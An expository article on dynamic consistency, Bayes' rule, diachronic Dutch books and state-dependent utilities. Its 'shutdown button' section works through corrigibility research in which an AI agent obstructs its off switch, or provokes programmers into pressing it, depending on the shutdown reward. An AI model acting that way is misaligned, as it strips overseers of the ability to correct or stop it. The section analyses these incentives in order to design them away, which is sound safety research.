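# Dynamic consistency and conditionalisation in agents with modified utilities or probability weights

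## Plans, later choices and updated beliefs

An agent that makes a plan and then learns something is dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out the plan when it chooses again. It conditionalises if it revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The standard model of rational choice in economics and philosophy is an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent is dynamically consistent as long as its utilities don't change and it conditionalises.

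Some theorists have deliberately changed the standard model. Economists have described agents that weight probabilities unevenly, because many people appear to do so. AI safety researchers have proposed agents that receive compensating utility when someone shuts them down, and agents that act as if a shutdown could not happen. These changes affect the utilities and probabilities on which dynamic consistency and conditionalisation depend, so whether each property still holds is an open question in each case.

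### States, acts and utilities

In Leonard Savage's 1954 version of decision theory, states are ways the world might be that the agent does not control, and outcomes are what the agent cares about. An event is a set of states, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Going without an umbrella leads to a very comfortable stroll if the day stays dry and a miserable one if it rains, while taking an umbrella leads to a comfortable stroll either way.

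Utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. Suppose the three strolls have utilities 10 (very comfortable), 7 (comfortable) and 0 (miserable). The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of the probability of the state times the utility of what the act yields there:

EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

If the chance of rain is 20 per cent, going without an umbrella scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 and taking one scores a certain 7, so the agent leaves it at home. If the chance rises to 40 per cent, going without scores only 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent takes the umbrella.

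The number that multiplies an outcome's utility in such a sum is its decision weight. In expected utility theory the decision weight is the probability, but the two can differ. For example, a nervous walker who thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent but chooses as though it were 40 per cent gives rain a decision weight of 0.4. A null event is one with decision weight zero. For a walker who treats rain as null, going without always scores 10, and outcomes in the rain cannot affect the choice. Savage's null events are those the agent is certain will not occur. The definition used here also includes events that the agent considers possible but ignores.

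### A tree with one chance event and one later choice

*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) uses a small decision tree, which shows choices and chance events in the order they occur. Someone will draw a ball from an urn that holds 90 amber, blue and green balls. Before the draw, the agent picks either a safe option, which pays ½ if the ball is amber or blue, or a bet whose colour it will name later. If the ball is green, both options pay the same amount x, which is either 0 or 1. If the ball is not green, the agent learns only this. If it took the bet, it then names amber or blue and wins 1 if it is right.

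A plan specifies a choice for every point the agent might reach. This fixes an outcome for every state, so a plan is an act and the same formula applies to it. Let the urn hold 45 amber, 15 blue and 30 green balls, and let utility equal the prize.

| Plan | Amber (½) | Blue (⅙) | Green (⅓) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | ½ | ½ | x | ⅓ + x/3 |
| Bet, then name amber | 1 | 0 | x | ½ + x/3 |
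| Bet, then name blue | 0 | 1 | x | ⅙ + x/3 |

The best plan is to bet and then name amber, whatever x may be.

In this tree, utility attaches to the end of each path. Much work in AI instead lets the agent collect some utility at every stage and adds it up. In *Aggregating utility across time*, the philosopher Schwarz objects that the sum then depends on where the zero of the scale is set. Eleven stages worth 1 each total more than a single stage worth 10, but if we subtract 2 from every stage, the long sequence totals −11 and the short one 8. This is awkward when a choice affects how many stages there will be, for example when the agent might be switched off. Schwarz would give a utility to the whole sequence, history included. If the agent's preferences will change along the way, Schwarz thinks the first choice should depend on the preferences the agent has at that time.

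Now suppose the draw has taken place and the agent learns that the ball is not green. To conditionalise is to adopt, on learning E and nothing more, the new probability

P_E(A) = P(A and E) / P(E)

The old probability of "not green" was ⅔ and the old probability of amber was ½, so the new probability of amber is ½ ÷ ⅔ = ¾. Blue rises from ⅙ to ¼, and green drops to zero. Amber is still three times as probable as blue, because the rule divides the probability of every surviving state by the same number. If P(E) is zero, the rule is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

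With the new probabilities, naming amber is worth ¾ and naming blue ¼. The agent names amber, as it had planned.

### Conditions on plans and later choices

That agreement is an instance of dynamic consistency: the agent's ranking of plans before an event matches its ranking of what remains of them once it learns of the event. Write ≽ for "at least as good as, beforehand" and ≽_E for the same relation after the agent has learned E. Then, for any f, g and h,

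(f if E, otherwise h) ≽ (g if E, otherwise h)  exactly when  f ≽_E g

In the urn, E is "not green", f is naming amber, g is naming blue and h is the payment x. The same holds for strict preference, so an agent that ranks the amber plan strictly higher before the draw must rank naming amber strictly higher after it. *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs* (Galanis, 2021) studies the two directions of the condition separately. The left-to-right direction means that the agent keeps its preference between plans after hearing the news, and the right-to-left direction means that it never forms a preference on hearing the news that it would have overruled in advance.

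Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, illustrate dynamic consistency with a firm that decides about production, learns whether its unit cost is high or low, and then decides about marketing. The firm is dynamically consistent if the complete instructions it would give a representative at the outset match the choices it would make itself at each point.

The same firm illustrates tree consequentialism, the condition that a choice depends only on what can still happen. Once the cost turns out to be high, the firm chooses its marketing without regard to what it would have earned if the cost had been low. (In the literature this condition is mostly called "consequentialism", but it is unrelated to the ethical doctrine.) An agent that meets both conditions can solve a tree by folding back, which means starting at the last choice, replacing it with the value of its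 best option, and working towards the root. In the urn example, the later choice is worth ¾, so taking the bet is worth ⅔ × ¾ + x/3 = ½ + x/3, as in the table.

The sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms, concerns a single moment and involves no learning. It requires that the ranking of two acts not depend on the states in which they give the same result. If the agent prefers a bet on amber to a bet on blue when a green ball pays nothing, it must also prefer it when a green ball pays 1 on either bet. The principle resembles tree consequentialism but is a different condition, because an agent can ignore closed branches at the later choice and still let the payment for green affect its comparison of amber and blue while planning. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) gives a formal proof of how closely these conditions are tied to Bayes' rule.

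### Why a later choice may differ from the plan

An agent that departs from its plan may still be consistent. That depends on which changed in the meantime: its information, its utilities or its weighting of probabilities.

The walker who leaves the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 20 per cent may look out of the window, see dark clouds, and take it after all. If clouds have a probability of 25 per cent and clouds followed by rain have a probability of 15 per cent, conditionalising on clouds raises the chance of rain to 60 per cent. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 7, against 4 for leaving it. This change of mind is consistent with the walker's earlier preferences, because the best plan was already to take the umbrella if there were clouds and leave it otherwise. That plan had an expected utility of 8.75, against 8 for never taking the umbrella and 7 for always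 taking it.

The standard example of changed tastes is Ulysses, who must sail past the Sirens. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he would most like to hear them unbound and then sail home. His second choice is to be tied to the mast, which is humiliating, and his last is to stay on the island for good. But he foresees that he will want to stay once he hears the song. The song will change what he wants without giving him any information about the island that he hadn't already allowed for. Because his later ranking of the same options will contradict his earlier one, he has himself tied up. Economists have studied such conflicts since Robert Strotz's work in the mid-1950s on people whose tastes shift over time. Some changes of taste cause no such conflict, such as doubling all one's utilities or reversing one's opinion of something no longer on offer, because they don't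 affect the remaining choices.

A change in how an agent weights probabilities is harder to spot, since its beliefs and tastes can both look faultless. Suppose an agent gives decision weight zero to any outcome less probable than 5 per cent and otherwise uses the true probability. An urn holds 90 green balls, 6 amber and 4 blue. If the ball drawn is not green, the agent can accept a gamble that gains 10 on amber and loses 100 on blue; in every other case it gets nothing. Before the draw, the agent plans to accept, because it counts the gain (0.06 × 10 = 0.6) but ignores the 4 per cent chance of a loss. Once it learns that the ball is not green, blue has a probability of 40 per cent and gets its full weight, so the gamble is worth 6 − 40 = −34 and the agent refuses. It has conditionalised correctly and values money as before, but the ratio of its decision weights on amber and blue has changed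 from 6 : 0 to 60 : 40.

Conditionalisation also changes the weights of an expected-utility agent, but it scales all the surviving weights by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same and so does the comparison between options inside E. If an expected-utility agent updated by a rule other than Bayes', it would change the ratios too, and could then depart from its earlier plan.

The weights can also shift because the agent does not know the probabilities. In another version of his example, Siniscalchi tells the agent only that 30 of the 90 balls are amber, and has it judge every bet by the least favourable mix of green and blue. Suppose a green ball pays 1. Before the draw, a plan to name blue wins on blue or green, which has a probability of exactly ⅔, while a plan to name amber wins on amber or green, which might have a probability of only ⅓. The agent therefore plans to name blue.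 After it hears "not green", amber is still worth at least ⅓, but blue might be worth nothing because there may be no blue balls, so the agent names amber. It abandons its plan even though it updated each candidate mix correctly by Bayes' rule. Its preferences already violated the sure-thing principle before the draw, since it would have planned to name amber if green paid nothing.

### The shutdown button

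Among designed agents, one with an off switch raises these questions most sharply. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask how to build an AI system that does not resist its programmers' corrections. They reduce the problem to three steps, in which the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts a second and final time. This is a tree with one chance event and one later choice, except that the first action can change the probability of the event, since the agent may well be able to influence whether anyone reaches the button.

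The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal utility U_N is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and they want a button because U_N may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility U_S rewards shutting down safely. The agent should maximise U_N while the button is unpressed and U_S once it is pressed. Soares and colleagues add that the agent should have no incentive to cause or prevent the press, and that any agents it builds should obey the button too.

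A designer can replace one utility function with another partway through without creating the conflict between earlier and later preferences that Ulysses faced. If the designer joins U_N and U_S into a single utility over whole sequences, with the press as part of the sequence, the agent can prefer from the start to carry on if the button is not pressed and shut down if it is. The press then only gives the agent information. The problem lies in the agent's first action, which can affect whether the button is pressed. Suppose that shutting down after a press gives a fixed reward R. If the agent leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 50 per cent and normal operation is worth 10. It can also give up 1 unit of that value to obstruct the button, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent, or to provoke the programmers, which raises it to 90 per cent.

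| Reward R | Leave the button alone | Obstruct it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward R for shutting down is low, the agent obstructs shutdown, and if R is high, it tries to get itself switched off, if necessary by doing something alarming. It leaves the shutdown button alone only when shutting down is worth about as much as carrying on. A designer could set R at that level, but a lottery win, the example in *Corrigibility*, would raise the value of carrying on and bring back the motive to obstruct. The proposed solution is to replace the fixed reward with a compensating term that keeps the values of shutting down and carrying on equal.

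Soares and colleagues consider adding penalties for deception and manipulation but find them unsatisfactory, because the agent still stands to gain from influencing its programmers and has every reason to search for a method the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather have an agent with no motive to influence its programmers in the first place.

Altering the weights can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering, which help the agent only by moving probability towards the better branch. If the agent gives the press a decision weight of zero while it chooses its first action, only normal operation counts. Leaving the button alone then scores 10, while obstructing it or provoking a press scores 9, for every value of R. The designer no longer has to get the reward right, and the agent can still honestly report a 50 per cent chance of a press when asked.

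Because the press is now a null event, a plan to shut down when the button is pressed and a plan to ignore it score exactly the same beforehand. Once the press has happened, however, the agent strictly prefers to shut down, so the formula for dynamic consistency, taken literally, fails. Theorists commonly make an exception for such cases. Siniscalchi, for instance, requires an earlier plan to remain optimal at a later point only if the agent reaches that point with positive probability. An agent that is certain no press will come can invoke this exception, but the case for applying it is much weaker if the agent puts the chance at 50 per cent and merely acts as if it were zero.

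## Why a consistent planner must conditionalise

In the urn example, the agent updated by Bayes' rule and then named the colour it had planned to name. Any agent that maximises expected utility, keeps its utilities fixed, and satisfies both dynamic consistency and tree consequentialism must update by Bayes' rule, at least after events to which it gave a positive probability.

### From consistent plans to Bayes' rule

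Suppose an employer is about to read a candidate's letter of recommendation. Of every 100 candidates like this one, 30 are strong and 70 are weak. All 30 strong candidates get favourable letters, and so do 20 of the weak ones. Let H be "the candidate is strong" and E be "the letter is favourable". Then P(E) = 0.5 and P(H and E) = 0.3, so the probability of H given E is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The employer maximises expected utility with the same utilities throughout, using probabilities P before she reads the letter and probabilities Q after reading a favourable one. We have not yet assumed any relation between P and Q.

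Tree consequentialism gives the first restriction. Once a favourable letter has arrived, two plans that differ only in what they yield after an unfavourable letter must be equally good. If Q still gave an unfavourable letter some probability, the employer would prefer whichever plan paid more after one, so Q(E) = 1.

Dynamic consistency does the rest. Suppose that after a favourable letter the employer can either take a bet, which yields utility 1 if the candidate is strong and 0 if not, or accept a certain utility c. After an unfavourable letter she gets h in any case. Beforehand, the plan to bet exceeds the plan to accept c by

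[P(H and E) + P(not E) · h] − [P(E) · c + P(not E) · h] = P(H and E) − c · P(E)

She therefore plans to bet if c is below P(H and E) / P(E), which is 0.6, and to accept c if it is above. Once she has read the letter, she bets if c is below Q(H) and accepts c if it is above. Her choices match her plans for every value of c only if

Q(H) = P(H and E) / P(E)

If Q(H) were 0.4 and the certain utility c were 0.5, for example, she would plan to bet, because 0.3 is more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but would later take the certain 0.5, because it is more than 0.4. Her plan and her later choice would conflict for any c between Q(H) and 0.6, so consistency requires Q(H) = 0.6. The same reasoning applies to every other event, so it determines all of Q.

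Conversely, an agent that follows Bayes' rule satisfies both conditions. *Conservative Updating* (2021) gives the standard result that, if preferences before and after the news follow expected utility, dynamic consistency and tree consequentialism are together necessary and sufficient for Bayesian updating. Half of dynamic consistency is enough. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, require only that a preference between plans still hold after the news. This rules out any Q(H) other than 0.6, because a lower value would make the employer abandon some planned bets and a higher value would make her abandon some planned certainties.

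The derivation needs a fine enough range of outcomes. If the only certain utilities on offer were 0 and 1, any Q(H) strictly between them would produce the planned choices. The derivation also needs the utilities to stay fixed, because a change in how much the employer cares about winning the bet could offset a wrong probability.

### What Epstein and Le Breton and Ghirardato prove

So far the argument has taken expected utility for granted. Economists have also asked how much of it follows from consistency itself.

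Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, keep Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle and add dynamic consistency. They also assume that the agent's choices between bets with the same prizes reveal which event it thinks more likely, both before and after it learns something. They prove that the agent's beliefs must be a probability and that it must update this probability by Bayes' rule. However, the agent need not maximise expected utility. It can have a Bayesian probability, weight it unevenly when it evaluates acts, and still carry out its plans, as long as it lets branches it can no longer reach influence its later choices.

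Ghirardato rules this out by also assuming tree consequentialism. He starts with a family of preferences, one for each event E the agent might learn, and derives both expected utility and Bayes' rule. He does not need the sure-thing principle as an axiom because tree consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply it. Under tree consequentialism, results outside E do not affect the agent's later ranking. Dynamic consistency makes the earlier ranking match the later one, so those results do not affect the earlier ranking either. Savage's remaining axioms then yield a utility function and a probability. Ghirardato's framework is "fully subjective", meaning that all probabilities come from the agent's preferences rather than from lotteries with stated odds.

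An agent whose plans violate the sure-thing principle must therefore give up dynamic consistency or tree consequentialism. Siniscalchi's agent, which judged bets on the urn by the least favourable mix of balls, gave up dynamic consistency. According to *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021), this is typical of models in which agents do not know the probabilities.

Statisticians use the same theorem when they treat a posterior distribution as a state of belief. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) explains that a prior and a likelihood form a joint model of parameters and data, and that conditioning on the data is the only dynamically consistent way to update this model.

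### The betting argument

Neither theorem explains what is wrong with being dynamically inconsistent. The best-known attempt to explain this comes from a course handout that the philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1972 and eventually published as *Why conditionalize?*. Lewis showed the handout to Paul Teller, who published the argument in 1973 and gave Lewis full credit.

The argument treats probabilities as prices. If the employer gives H a probability of 0.6, she regards 0.6 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if H is true, and will buy or sell at that price. Now suppose she plans to be cautious about letters. After a favourable one she will raise her probability that the candidate is strong from 0.3 to only 0.4, although her present probability for H given E is 0.6. A bookmaker who knows her probabilities and her plan, but knows no more than she does about the candidate, can offer her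 these trades:

1. Before she opens the letter, she pays 0.6 for a ticket on H. If the letter is unfavourable, she gets her money back.
2. At the same time, she accepts a side bet that pays her 0.1 if the letter is favourable and costs her 0.1 if it isn't. This is fair because P(E) = 0.5.
3. If the letter is favourable, she sells the ticket back for 0.4, which is by then her fair price.

| | Favourable, strong | Favourable, weak | Unfavourable |
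|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought at 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Side bet | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Ticket sold at 0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 | no sale |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

She loses 0.1 whatever happens. In general, the guaranteed loss is P(E) times the gap between the conditional probability and the planned one, which here is 0.5 × 0.2. If her planned probability were above 0.6, the bookmaker would reverse every trade.

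A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. This one is diachronic, or spread over time, because the agent cannot make the last trade at the same time as the others. Talbott (2008) makes this point about a similar example in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*.

The bookmaker has to know the employer's plan in advance. If she had no settled plan, or intended to conditionalise and then ended up at 0.4 on the day, the bookmaker could not have known which way to trade before she opened the letter. For this reason *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) describes Lewis's conclusion as the norm that an agent ought to *plan* to update by conditioning. An agent that adopts the right plan and then ignores it violates dynamic consistency but does not expose itself to a guaranteed loss.

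### Is a loss spread over time irrational?

In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), David Christensen compares an agent at two times to a married couple. Suppose the wife gives H a probability of 0.6 and the husband gives it 0.4. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket on H at 0.6, buy one from him at 0.4, and take a sure 0.2 from the household. Nobody would conclude that either spouse is irrational or that married people must agree about everything. Christensen sees no more reason to demand agreement between a person's beliefs at different times.

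Unlike the couple, who never made a plan together, the employer accepts both prices before she opens the letter. She considers 0.6 a fair price for a ticket that counts only if the letter is favourable, and she intends to sell it for 0.4 in exactly that case. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) describes this mistake without a bookmaker, as a pair of decisions, one before the evidence and one after, in which the agent's own probabilities lead it to options that are certain to be worse by its own standards than others it could have chosen. The employer would have been 0.1 better off in all three cases if she had declined every trade.

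This answer works only if the employer planned her change of belief. Suppose she merely predicts that she will end up at 0.4, because she knows that a hypnotist will get to her first. The bookmaker can still take his 0.1, but it's hard to see what she has done wrong. Diachronic Dutch books also support the Reflection principle, which requires agents to align their present beliefs with the beliefs they expect to have. That principle faces many convincing counterexamples. Rachael Briggs proposed a "suppositional test" to keep the argument for conditionalisation while discarding the one for Reflection. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects the test, arguing that it sets too strict a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. If that criticism is right, a guaranteed loss over time does not prove irrationality by itself, and the case against the employer rests on her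 having chosen both prices herself.

Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos raise a more practical objection in *Against Conditionalization* (1990). An agent that sees the whole series of bets coming can avoid the loss by refusing to take part, without changing how it updates.

Refusing doesn't always help. Suppose there is no bookmaker, and the only offer is a ticket on H for 0.5, made after the letter. The cautious employer turns it down because she now values it at 0.4. Before she opened the letter, she would have valued a plan to buy after a favourable letter at 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05. Her way of updating leads her to refuse the ticket, and by refusing she loses that amount in expectation. The 2019 essay lists this as a separate argument for conditionalisation, based on expected utility rather than guaranteed losses.

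If the employer foresaw this, she would pay up to 0.05 to commit herself to buying. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, model agents like this, who do not follow Bayes' rule but anticipate how they will update and plan accordingly. In *Conservative Updating*, agents who react too weakly to evidence may abandon a plan, but not when the planned option was better whether or not the evidence arrived.

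A critic can still object that the figure of 0.05 comes from evaluating the later choice with probabilities the employer no longer holds. This is true, and probably the deepest disagreement here, because in every argument in this group the earlier assessment overrides the later one. That seems reasonable if the employer has learned only that the letter is favourable, since she had already worked out what a favourable letter would indicate about the candidate. But if she has also found a mistake in her earlier reasoning, she has learned more than E, and her old probability for H given E is no longer a good guide.

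### Events with no weight in the plan

The guaranteed loss is proportional to P(E), so it disappears when P(E) is zero. The derivation of Bayes' rule also fails in that case, because P(H and E) − c · P(E) is zero for every c, and beforehand the employer has no preference about what to do after E. Dynamic consistency, with the usual exception for null events, therefore doesn't constrain her later choice.

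An employer who was certain of a favourable letter but receives an unfavourable one can draw any conclusion about the candidate without being dynamically inconsistent. *Inertial Updating* (2023), which studies agents that move to the nearest set of beliefs compatible with the news, calls this a major drawback of the standard model.

Yet people do seem to have reasonable beliefs about what would follow from events they had ruled out. In *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, Siniscalchi describes a firm that is "virtually certain" that neither battery-powered nor fuel-cell cars are viable. The firm prefers not to do the research if it has to pay part of the costs, but if a subsidy covers them in full, it prefers to investigate one of the technologies in case that technology turns out to be viable. It can also have a definite opinion about fuel cells if batteries prove viable, although Bayes'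 rule could not have produced that opinion.

One way to fill the gap is to give the agent conditional probabilities for every event from the start, including events of probability zero. The economist Roger Myerson called such a collection a conditional probability system. Its members must satisfy

P(A given C) = P(A given B) · P(B given C)

whenever A is part of B and B is part of C. If B has probability zero given C, both sides are zero and the equation leaves P(A given B) open. The agent is therefore free to choose its first beliefs after a null event, but it must then apply Bayes' rule to them as further news arrives. *Inertial Updating* shows that a stronger version of dynamic consistency, which extends to null events, characterises agents of this type.

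The exception does not cover events that are merely very unlikely. Noor and Yang mention a 2012 model by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, in which the agent follows Bayes' rule after events it anticipated but reconsiders its prior after sufficiently surprising ones. Such an agent can violate dynamic consistency if the surprising events had positive probability.

An agent can give an event positive probability but zero decision weight, as with the ignored shutdown press. Bayes' rule is then well defined after the event, but the agent's earlier preferences give it no reason to follow the rule.

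### Evidence that does not form a partition

Both the derivation and the betting argument assume that the agent knows in advance what it might learn, that exactly one of these events will occur, and that it will learn which. Such a set of events, for example "the letter is favourable" and "the letter is unfavourable", is called a partition.

The Monty Hall problem shows what can happen when the events an agent might learn overlap. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty door from the other two. The contestant learns either "it isn't behind door 2" or "it isn't behind door 3", and both are true if the prize is behind door 1. If she conditionalises on the one she learns, her probability for door 1 rises from ⅓ to ½ whichever door the host opens. A bookmaker can therefore buy a ticket on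 door 1 from her for ⅓ beforehand and sell it back to her for ½ afterwards. She is certain to lose ⅙, even though she applied the formula correctly to the event she learned.

Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, makes the assumption precise. If the agent might learn E, anything else it might learn instead must be incompatible with E. He argues that without this assumption, agents that conditionalise can be vulnerable to a Dutch book while others are immune. He concludes that the diachronic arguments do not establish conditionalisation as a general rule.

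The contestant can avoid the loss by describing her evidence more fully. "The host opened door 2" and "the host opened door 3" do form a partition. If the host chooses at random whenever both doors are empty, conditionalising on either of these leaves the probability of door 1 at ⅓. The definition of conditionalisation applies to an agent that learns E "and nothing more", and the contestant has learned both that a door is empty and that the host opened it. But this remedy requires her to know every way she might receive news. If an agent receives a kind of message it had never thought of, it has no partition that includes that message.

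Sometimes evidence doesn't make anything certain. If the employer glimpses the letter in poor light, her probability that it is favourable may rise from 0.5 to only 0.8. The standard extension of Bayes' rule, due to Richard Jeffrey, keeps the conditional probabilities fixed and changes their weights. Her new probability for H is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48. Gallow's criticism also applies to the Dutch book arguments for this rule.

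### Bayesian about which signals?

Economists often build the arrival of evidence into the model, as the contestant had to. The agent then has preferences over plans that depend both on the state of the world and on the signal it receives. Noor and Yang review what dynamic consistency implies in this setting. An expected-utility agent is dynamically consistent if and only if there is some subjective signal process π, which gives the probability of each signal in each state, such that the agent updates by Bayes' rule according to π. The process is unique, because the agent's preferences over plans reveal its joint probability for states and signals:

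π(s given ω) = P(ω and s) / P(ω)

Here ω is a state and s is a signal. The proof follows the derivation above, with "signal s arrives" in place of E, and assumes that every signal has positive probability. The process π need not be the true one, or the one someone described to the agent.

This makes it harder to call an agent non-Bayesian. Suppose a second employer has heard the official figures about letters but suspects that half of all referees praise everyone. Of 100 candidates, she expects all 30 strong ones to get favourable letters. Of the 70 weak ones, 35 have honest referees, who write 10 favourable letters, and the other 35 get praise regardless. That makes 75 favourable letters, 30 of them for strong candidates, so she conditionalises and arrives at 0.4. Someone who knew only the official figures and her final opinion could not tell her from the cautious employer who lost money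 to the bookmaker. The two employers differ in what they would agree to beforehand. The suspicious employer would pay only 0.4 for a ticket that counts if the letter is favourable, and she would sell it for the same price later, so the bookmaker gains nothing.

To decide whether an agent is Bayesian, one has to check whether its later choices agree with the plans it made for each signal. Comparing its opinions with the stated probabilities is not enough, and an observer who sees only the agent's beliefs has even less evidence. Noor and Yang cite a 2016 result by Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv, according to which a sequence of beliefs is compatible with Bayes' rule as long as the prior lies strictly inside the range spanned by the possible posteriors. The employer's prior of 0.3 lies between 0, her probability after an unfavourable letter, and 0.4, so some signal process will fit. None would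 fit if every possible letter raised her opinion of the candidate.

Noor and Yang's own contribution is a way to recognise distrust without observing bets on the signals. Suppose the official figures change so that honest referees write favourable letters half as often, for strong and weak candidates alike. An employer who fully trusts the figures stays at 0.6, because halving both rates leaves their ratio unchanged. Noor and Yang call this property homogeneity. For the suspicious employer, a favourable letter is now more likely than before to come from someone who praises everyone. Out of 200 candidates she expects 125 favourable letters, 45 of them for strong candidates, so her probability that a candidate with a favourable letter is strong falls from 0.4 to 0.36.

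They prove that an agent that satisfies all their axioms for Bayesian updating except possibly homogeneity behaves as if it applied Bayes' rule to a mixture of the stated process and its own alternative. The weight on the stated process measures the agent's trust in it. The leading models of non-Bayesian updating, including that of Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, preserve homogeneity, so an agent that reacts differently when a signal merely becomes rarer is more likely to be distrustful than non-Bayesian. This test assumes that the agent's trust and its alternative theory stay the same while the stated figures vary, which is doubtful if the figures affect how credible the source seems.

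Such distrust may be common. In an experiment by Hu (2026) that Noor and Yang cite, 95 per cent of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in the signal process described to them. But an employer who wrongly suspects honest referees will misjudge many candidates, while still satisfying dynamic consistency and updating by Bayes' rule.

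## When changing utilities amounts to changing probabilities

The derivation of Bayes' rule needed fixed utilities because a change in utilities can exactly offset a wrong probability. If a designer multiplies all of an agent's utilities in some event by a positive number k, the agent makes the same choices as one that multiplies the event's probability by k and then rescales all its probabilities to sum to 1.

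### Two factors of one product

Expected utility adds up terms of the form P(s) · u(f(s)), one for each state, and multiplying either factor by k has the same effect on the term. If we scale the probabilities of all states in E, they sum to k · P(E) + P(not E) instead of 1. Dividing by this total restores the sum. Since the total is the same for every act, the division leaves the ranking of acts alone. The new probability of E is

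P′(E) = k · P(E) / (k · P(E) + P(not E))

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will press its shutdown button, and it cannot affect this chance. Its designer multiplies all utilities after a press by ¼. The weight of a press falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and the weight of no press stays at 0.8, so the effective probability of a press is 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.059.

If the agent hasn't made a backup, it would lose 10 units of unsaved work in a press. It would give up as much as 0.2 × 10 = 2 units to make a backup without the multiplier, but only about 0.59 with it. An observer who sees the smaller figure can't tell whether the agent thinks a press is unlikely or cares less about what happens after one.

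By contrast, if the agent cannot influence the press, adding a constant to all utilities after a press does not change how the agent ranks its acts, because it raises the expected utility of every act by the same amount.

### Why choices do not reveal beliefs

Utility is state-dependent if the same outcome is worth more in some states than in others. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, adapts an example from letters between the economist Robert Aumann and Savage. A man is paralysed, and his wife thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within the year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover, and she is willing to pay at most $10,000 for it.

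If a dollar were worth the same to her whether or not he recovered, this would mean that she gave his recovery a probability of 90 per cent. But she values money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. In the example, she values it 81 times as much and gives his recovery a probability of 10 per cent. Her expected loss from paying the premium if he recovers is then 0.1 × 81 × 10 = 81, and her expected gain from the policy if he doesn't is 0.9 × 90 = 81, so she is indifferent at that price.

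The same method works for any belief. Let μ be the wife's actual belief and μ̃ any other that gives every state a positive probability. If we multiply her utility in each state s by μ(s)/μ̃(s), every act has the same expected utility under μ̃ as it had under μ. Even a complete record of her choices among acts would therefore fit both the original belief and utilities and the new ones.

Paying her for an accurate forecast doesn't help either. A quadratic scoring rule deducts a penalty that grows with the square of the forecast's error, which normally makes an honest forecast the best choice. But the wife would report a 90 per cent chance that her husband recovers, because she minds the penalty much more if he does.

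Savage dealt with the problem by assuming that utilities don't vary by state. His axioms don't establish this. They require the wife to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and she does, since she always prefers more money to less. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, points out that such axioms guarantee only that some description of her preferences has state-independent utilities, not that this description is the correct one. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, calls the assumption arbitrary and untestable. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

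Some theorists deny that there is a problem, because every description of the wife predicts the same choices among acts. This answer is good enough if one only wants to predict those choices. Tsakas replies that people often want to know what someone believes for other reasons. For instance, the husband's employer might extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80 per cent, and might rely on the wife's opinion. The employer would make the wrong decision if he inferred that opinion from her insurance.

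### What could separate belief from utility

The proposed remedies all add something to ordinary choices among acts. In the 1980s Edi Karni and colleagues suggested using hypothetical choices, such as how the wife would insure if the chance of recovery were 50 per cent. Because the probability is given, her answer shows how much more a dollar is worth to her in one state than in the other, but researchers have to trust her answers about situations she isn't in. Jacques Drèze's older approach uses choices through which the agent affects which state comes about. In Jay Lu's more recent method, researchers give the agent information and observe how its choices respond. This method relies on choices that vary at random, so it may need a large data set.

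Tsakas proposes asking instead about a proxy, his term for something correlated with the state. Suppose the wife learns that her husband is in a trial of a drug that probably speeds recovery, with equal chances of receiving the drug or a placebo. The researcher asks her how likely it is that he received the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. A bet on the first question counts only if he recovers, so the value of a dollar to her in that state multiplies both sides of the bet and cancels out.

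Suppose she answers 0.125 and 0.75. If x is her probability that he recovers, given that he is in the trial, then

0.125x + 0.75(1 − x) = 0.5

and x is 0.4. "Placebo and recovery" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05, so her probability of recovery given the placebo is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 10 per cent. Since a placebo doesn't affect his chances, this is also what she believed before she heard of the trial.

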